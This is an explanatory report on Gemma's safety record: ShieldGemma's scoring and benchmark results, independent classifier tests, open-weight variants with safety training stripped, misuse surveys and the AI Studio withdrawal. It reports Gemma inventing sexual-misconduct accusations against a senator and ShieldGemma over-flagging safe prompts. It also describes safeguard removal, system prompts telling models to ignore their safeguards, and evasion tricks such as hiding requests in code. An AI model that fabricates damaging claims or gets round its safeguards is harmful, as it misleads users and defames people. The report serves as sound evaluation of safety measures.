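ShieldGemma checks text against one policy at a time. Its input contains the text, the policy's wording, and a question about whether the text violates the policy. Google fine-tuned the models to begin their output with "Yes" or "No". The input also includes an instruction to give step-by-step reasoning after the verdict, but the score depends only on the first output token.

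The score is

P(violation) = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α),

where LL is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.1, with the rest spread over other tokens. With T = 1 and α = 0, the settings Google used in its tests, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

Raising either T or α moves the score toward one half. Setting T to 2 replaces each probability with its square root and lowers the score to about 0.63. Keeping T at 1 and setting α to 0.1 gives 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67.

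The developer then chooses a threshold. By default, Mozilla.ai's guardrail library passes a prompt if its score is below 0.5, according to the library's *ShieldGemma* documentation. Our example, with a score of 0.75, would fail at that setting but pass with a threshold of 0.8. A developer might use 0.3 for a children's homework helper, accepting more false alarms, and 0.8 for a crime novelist's writing tool.

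Google bases the overall verdict on the highest score across the policies. Checking both the prompt and the answer against all four advertised policies takes eight separate judgements per exchange. The added computation and delay are a good reason to offer a 2B model.

### Google's own results

F1 depends on the threshold, so Zeng and colleagues also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, or AU-PRC. As the threshold falls, a classifier catches more harmful content but usually flags more harmless content too. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it summarises how well the classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of harmful items in the data, roughly 0.41 for Google's own test set.

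The table gives F1 first and AU-PRC second. OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat are external datasets of prompts and other text. Llama Guard is Meta's family of safety classifiers, and WildGuard comes from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | Google's prompts | Google's answers | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.825 / 0.887 | 0.743 / 0.802 | 0.812 / 0.887 | 0.704 / 0.778 |
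| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.828 / 0.894 | 0.753 / 0.817 | 0.821 / 0.907 | 0.694 / 0.782 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.830 / 0.883 | 0.758 / 0.806 | 0.805 / 0.886 | 0.729 / 0.811 |
| Llama Guard 1 7B | – | – | 0.758 / 0.847 | 0.616 / 0.626 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | – | – | 0.761 / – | 0.471 / – |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.779 / – | 0.656 / – | 0.721 / – | 0.708 / – |
| GPT-4 | 0.810 / 0.847 | 0.713 / 0.749 | 0.705 / – | 0.683 / – |

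The ShieldGemma paper's abstract lists a 10.8% improvement in AU-PRC over Llama Guard. This is the percentage-point difference between ShieldGemma 9B and the first version of Llama Guard, averaged over the two external datasets. The 9B model led by 6.0 points on OpenAI Moderation and 15.6 points on ToxicChat, so most of the gain comes from ToxicChat. The relative improvement would be about 15%, so the 10.8% figure, if anything, understates the result.

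The team also wrote that all three ShieldGemma models outperform all the baselines. This is true on average, but on ToxicChat, WildGuard's F1 of 0.708 beats the 2B and 9B models and trails only the 27B model. The comparison also favours ShieldGemma, because the team reported F1 at the best threshold for models that output probabilities. WildGuard gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so it has no threshold to tune.

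Model size made little difference to ShieldGemma's performance. On the external datasets, the 27B model's average AU-PRC was less than 2 points above the 2B model's, and on Google's own prompts the 2B model scored slightly higher.

The results on Google's own data are weaker evidence than those on the outside datasets, because the test examples came from the same pipeline as ShieldGemma's training examples and their labels were based on the same policies. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison less favourable to GPT-4, which had no such training. Hate speech also makes up almost half of the harmful test examples.

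The team published results by harm type for only four of the six harms. The test set had 70 examples of violence and 40 of obscenity, too few to judge performance on either reliably. The generated data was all in English, and the model card lists English as the only supported language. The team warned that ShieldGemma may be too cautious and block acceptable answers, and advised developers to adjust their thresholds.

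### Independent tests

Outside researchers have mostly found the opposite problem, that ShieldGemma misses a lot of harmful content. Two of the broadest comparisons are *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 safety classifiers against policies from eight fields, and *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 on English and Chinese text. *Poly-Guard* has two authors affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

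| Model | Kang: messaging | Kang: finance | Kang: cybersecurity | Wu: prompts | Wu: answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 4.8 | 0.0 | 26.8 | 49.4 | 50.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.7 | 1.9 | 51.3 | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| Llama Guard 1 7B | 33.1 | 23.7 | 61.9 | 39.9 | 34.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61.2 | 49.6 | 81.6 | 73.1 | 66.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 76.0 | 86.5 | 80.2 | 86.4 | 69.9 |

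The finance result is unsurprising, since ShieldGemma has no policy against fraud or insider trading. Messaging is a fairer test because harassment and hate speech are common problems there. The 9B model caught only 30 percent of the harmful messaging examples, while WildGuard caught 85 percent. WildGuard is slightly older than ShieldGemma, so progress since 2024 cannot explain the difference.

In Wu and colleagues' test, 57 percent of the prompts were unsafe, and many used tricks such as hiding a request inside code. A filter that blocked every prompt would score about 73. ShieldGemma 9B scored 60.5, so it must have missed at least a third of the unsafe prompts, unless its flags were less accurate than chance. The 9B model did better in Chinese (64.5) than in English (59.4), so language was not the main problem. The best prompt classifier, PolyGuard 8B, scored 91.2.

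Other studies show the same pattern outside ShieldGemma's policies. *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in specialised domains, reports that ShieldGemma 9B wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of safe prompts but missed about 90 percent of harmful ones. According to *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the 27B model flagged 6 percent of English misinformation prompts and none in Igbo. Misinformation is not among the six harms, so the misinformation result reflects a gap in coverage more than a fault in the classifier.

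Some evidence also supports Google's warning about excessive caution. *ExpGuard* reports that ShieldGemma flagged an average of 9.4 percent of safe prompts on public benchmarks. The figure was 17.2 percent on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that contain alarming words.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports a much better result for ShieldGemma 2B, which blocked more than 98 percent of harmful medical queries and only 1.3 percent of benign ones, while a small Llama Guard 3 model blocked 6.4 percent of the benign ones. This is hard to reconcile with the *ExpGuard* result, especially since the smaller ShieldGemma model did better. The harmful queries may have been more blatant, or the researchers may have used a policy that suited the queries.

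Policy wording could matter a good deal here. Google says ShieldGemma is "highly sensitive" to how a developer describes the policy, and outside testers often need a broader description than Google's. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis put weapons, fraud, privacy, hate and harassment into a single "No Dangerous Content" policy, and noted that this made ShieldGemma's task broader than the one Google advertised. Thresholds could also matter, since Kang and colleagues scored each model's yes-or-no output, whereas Google reported ShieldGemma at its best threshold. A lower threshold would catch more harmful content, though probably not enough to close a gap as wide as the one in messaging.

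The Qwen team at Alibaba, which makes a rival classifier, published more favourable figures in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Across seven English prompt benchmarks, ShieldGemma 9B averaged an F1 of 70.4 and the 27B model 70.0. The scores on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation match Google's exactly, so the team may have taken them from Google's report. On the other five benchmarks, the 9B model averaged 68.3, and its lowest score was 54.2, on WildGuardTest.

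These tests do not support the launch post's description of ShieldGemma as "the industry-leading safety classifiers". ShieldGemma beat the first Llama Guard on some of them, as Google said, but WildGuard was usually well ahead. Developers could still get good results from ShieldGemma on the four harms it targets, after testing the policy wording and threshold on examples from their own application. They can also fine-tune it for their needs, according to Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* product page.

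### ShieldGemma 2 and later classifiers

*Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) announced ShieldGemma 2 in March 2025. The 4B model, built on Gemma 3, checks images for sexual content, dangerous content and gore. Gemini labelled its training data, whereas people had labelled the data for the first version. The technical report, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), gives F1 scores from 85.0 to 93.7 out of 100 on Google's own synthetic images. On sexual images from an outside dataset, which Google relabelled to fit its own policy, the model scored 64.2, compared with 57.1 for GPT-4o mini.

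Google did not replace the text classifiers at that point, and in January 2026 its *ShieldGemma* page still offered the three 2024 models for text. Other developers have kept the same basic design. Shieldstral, a 3B classifier that Mistral released in August 2026, also takes a policy in plain language and turns the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, Mistral trained it on pairs of very similar policies, with texts that broke one but not the other, so that it would follow the wording more reliably.

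## What outside tests and public use showed after release

Anyone with the weights could test Gemma without asking Google, but the large safety comparisons of 2024 gave it little coverage. *HELM Safety*, run at Stanford University by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, tested 24 prominent models on five safety benchmarks that November. It included two Gemini 1.5 models but no version of Gemma.

### An independent safety grade

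Gemma 2 9B appears in AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The benchmark covers twelve kinds of harm, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, defamation and unqualified medical advice. Each system receives English prompts like those a malicious or vulnerable person with little expertise might write, and specialised evaluator models flag answers that break the rules.

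MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades each system by how often it breaks the rules compared with a reference. MLCommons built the reference from the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion weights.

| Grade | Harmful answers, relative to the reference | Systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very Good | less than half as many | Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Phi 3.5 MoE |
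| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large with output moderation |
| Fair | more than 1.5 times as many | Ministral 8B, Mistral Large |
| Poor | more than 3 times as many | OLMo 7B |

No system earned the top grade, Excellent, which requires that fewer than 0.1 percent of answers break the rules.

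Gemma did well even though MLCommons tested it as a standalone model. Most of its rivals ran behind APIs, which can include the developer's own filters, but Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored one grade lower than Gemma. Output moderation raised both Mistral models from Fair to Good, which supports Google's advice that developers add a safety classifier.

The MLCommons test is better evidence than Google's own comparison with GPT-4o, because an outside body ran it and it covered more rivals. But it covered only the 9B model and single prompts, and MLCommons warned of substantial uncertainty in the grades. The benchmark counts only harmful answers, so refusing harmless requests doesn't lower a model's grade. MLCommons also tested Gemma as Google released it, so the results are little evidence of how safe the versions other people made are.

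### Downloads and altered versions

According to Google DeepMind, Gemma models had more than 400 million downloads by 2 April 2026. On 20 August, Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that downloads had passed one billion and that developers had published more than 100,000 variants.

The billion downloads cover the whole Gemma family. TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* pointed out that Google did not break the figure down by model, year or platform, or explain how it counted. A Google engineer said the count excludes Gemma's use within Android and Chrome. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person may download the same model onto several machines. Roughly 600 million came in the five months after Gemma 4's release, so the 2024 models probably account for a minority of the total.

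Most variants are ordinary adaptations, but outsiders can also remove the safety training from open weights. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 altered models from the main open families and found that they complied with an average of 80 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2 percent for unmodified models.

Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories of such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Gemma's share rose from 4.2 percent before March 2025 to 11.9 percent afterwards. Sokhansanj suggested that Gemma's range of sizes made it convenient to modify. Gemma 3 also came out in March 2025, and a popular new model would raise the share by itself.

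*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a later and larger count by 10a Labs, found 12,360 repositories linked to the removal of safety training between January 2024 and March 2026. About 57 percent of the modified models derived from Western models, and Gemma made up 17 percent of the Western ones whose origin was known. 10a Labs gave no total for Gemma, but these shares imply roughly a thousand repositories, or about 1 percent of the variants Google counts. Many would be duplicates, because other people repackaged each altered model 2.4 times on average. The estimate is rough, since 10a Labs used a language model to classify the repositories and did not check its accuracy against human judgement.

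Copies make these models hard to withdraw. After 10a Labs collected its data, a Hugging Face profile that had published 936 compressed versions disappeared, but copies remained available elsewhere.

Google's later models had the same weakness. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that an altered Gemma 3 had answered requests about chemical weapons and card fraud. The Irish Times also carried the story, as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). One developer told the Financial Times that he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that this was a known technical challenge for all open models, and that it rigorously evaluated its own models before launch to help prevent such cases.

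### Evidence of misuse

In June 2024, four months after the first Gemma models were released, Google said it had received no reports of malicious use of Gemma. Researchers have since found much misuse of open models in general but could trace little of it to Gemma.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified more than 11,000 models without effective safeguards. They found 52 web applications that used such models to offer services such as sexual role-play and help writing malicious code, and 32 related listings on underground forums. Their definition is broad enough to include pretrained models that never had safety training, such as Mistral 7B, and would arguably include Google's own pretrained Gemma models.

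10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards, and classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. The Dolphin family of altered models powered 30 percent of them. The hacking tools that 10a Labs described in detail ran on a version of Mistral's Mixtral model, not on Gemma.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* gives more direct evidence that people were running Gemma 2 where others could abuse it. For the study, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days scanning the internet for computers running Ollama, a program for using open models at home or at work. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet. The researchers found 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries. Gemma 2 was the third most common model family,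 after Llama and Qwen2, whether they counted machines, observations or days online.

An attacker could use such a machine to write spam or phishing messages while its owner paid for the electricity. At least 201 machines had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. A Reuters story on the research, carried by LexisNexis as *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, reports that the researchers could read the instructions for about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5 percent of these could enable harmful activity. These figures cover all model families. They show an opportunity for misuse, and probably intent in some cases, but not how many crimes people committed with Gemma. Google did not respond to Reuters' questions.

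NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* described several cases in May 2026. In one, a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an altered model to research explosives. NPR did not name the model, and called the evidence anecdotal because developers cannot see what people ask models that run on users' own computers.

The lack of reports to Google is weak evidence that Gemma has caused no serious harm. For a case to reach the company, someone has to notice the harm, discover that a language model was involved, identify the model, and tell Google. Suppose that ten serious cases occurred and each had a 5 percent chance of reaching Google. The chance that Google would hear of none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If Google could detect half of all cases, as it might with Gemini on its own servers, the chance of missing all ten would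 be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent, so a lack of known cases would be much stronger evidence of safety for Gemini than for Gemma.

Outside findings are consistent with either modest or considerable misuse of Gemma. Criminals who wanted an open model had many to choose from, and the documented cases are more often linked to the Llama and Mistral families.

### Gemma Scope and safety research

Google had argued that safety researchers need open weights, and in July 2024 it also gave them Gemma Scope, a set of tools for examining Gemma 2's internal activity. It announced Gemma Scope together with ShieldGemma.

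As a language model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. Gemma Scope consists of hundreds of sparse autoencoders, small networks that try to separate these concepts into "features". An autoencoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features f(x), and then tries to reconstruct x from it:

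f(x) = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f(x) + b₂,

where the matrices W and the vectors b are learned, and σ sets every feature below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second adds a penalty of λ for each active feature. The autoencoder must therefore describe each activation with only a few features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of a city or a mistake in computer code. Researchers can check this by reading the passages that activate a feature, or by strengthening it and observing how the model's answers change.

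Gemma Scope covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and selected layers of the 27B model. Training it took about 15 percent as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B. Few university groups could have paid for that much computation.

Outside researchers soon used the tools to find problems with the underlying method, sparse autoencoders. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) studied features that seemed to detect words starting with a particular letter. One feature was active for most words starting with S but not for "short", because a separate feature for that word was active instead. This matters for safety because a feature that appears to detect deception could miss some cases for the same reason. *AxBench* (2025), from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, compared ways of detecting concepts in Gemma 2 and steering its answers. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods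 at both, and ordinary written instructions worked best for steering.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view in March 2025. It reported that simpler detectors spotted harmful intent in prompts better than sparse autoencoders did, and it gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team still released Gemma Scope 2 that December, covering Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and adding tools for following a computation from one layer to the next.

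The research benefit Google promised was real, although much of what people learned was that a promising method had serious flaws. Open research can also help people remove safeguards. Sokhansanj notes that one common way of doing so grew out of studies of how models represent refusal.

### The withdrawal from AI Studio

The best-documented complaint about Gemma involved a copy that Google hosted on AI Studio, its website where developers can try the company's models in a browser. US Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Gemma had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from the site hours after she published the letter on 31 October 2025. Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*, quoting Ars Technica, noted that Google was vague about its reasons but that the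 removal appeared to be connected to the letter.

In *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), a statement from Blackburn's office, the senator called Gemma's "so-called 'hallucinations'" dangerous and accused Google of a long history of smearing conservatives. Language models can invent damaging claims about anyone, so this case alone cannot show political bias, though it is evidence that a serious failure can happen without a malicious user or an altered model. Gemma 2 9B had earned a good overall grade on AILuminate, which includes defamation among its harms, but a model with a low average rate of harmful answers can still produce individual failures like this one.

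According to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, Google blamed the misuse of a model meant for developers and kept Gemma available through its API. Removing Gemma from AI Studio made casual visitors less likely to treat it as a source of facts about real people. It did not correct the model or affect copies that people had already downloaded or that other companies hosted. Even if Google released an improved version, it could not make anyone switch to it.

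### The Apache 2.0 licence

Google gave up more of its formal control in April 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The licence lets people use, change and share the models for any purpose if they keep the required notices. Google's list of prohibited uses for Gemma still covers the 2024 models but not Gemma 4.

Google DeepMind said it made the change so that researchers and developers could modify the models as they saw fit, control where they ran them, and be clear about their rights without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

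This was close to what critics of the earlier terms had wanted. They had complained that Gemma was not open source, and that Google could restrict its use after a company had built a product on it. The old terms did, however, give Google a legal claim against companies it could identify.

Many people ignore such terms. Lin and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the open models behind the applications they studied were used in breach of their licences. Dropping Google's restrictions probably removed little practical protection, and it gave honest developers a good deal of certainty. Laws against fraud, harassment and other crimes apply regardless of the licence.

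Other critics think releasing the weights is too risky under any licence. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that people can use their own copy of a capable model "for great things and terrible things". Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, worried that an altered chatbot might encourage an isolated person to carry out an attack. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance was more moderate, telling Reuters that labs are not responsible for every misuse but must anticipate foreseeable harms and provide tools to reduce them.

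Defenders reply that models without safeguards also have legitimate uses. Schwartz himself mentioned cybersecurity research, and Hunter said police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards compared AI models to search engines and argued that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power.

For the 2024 models, critics have a weaker case on catastrophic harm than on everyday abuse. Epoch AI's *Gemma 2 9B* page ranks the model 199th of 240 on a general capability index, down from 25th of 62 at its release, so it offers little to someone who could run a newer open model. Spam, harassment and simple fraud can be done with a much less capable model, and Gemma being free and private may matter more for these uses.

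Some researchers hope that leaving dangerous material out of the training data will make open models safer, even after someone alters them. NPR reported early evidence that this can reduce harmful answers about biological weapons. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that it could also leave a model unable to recognise when someone was using it for harm.
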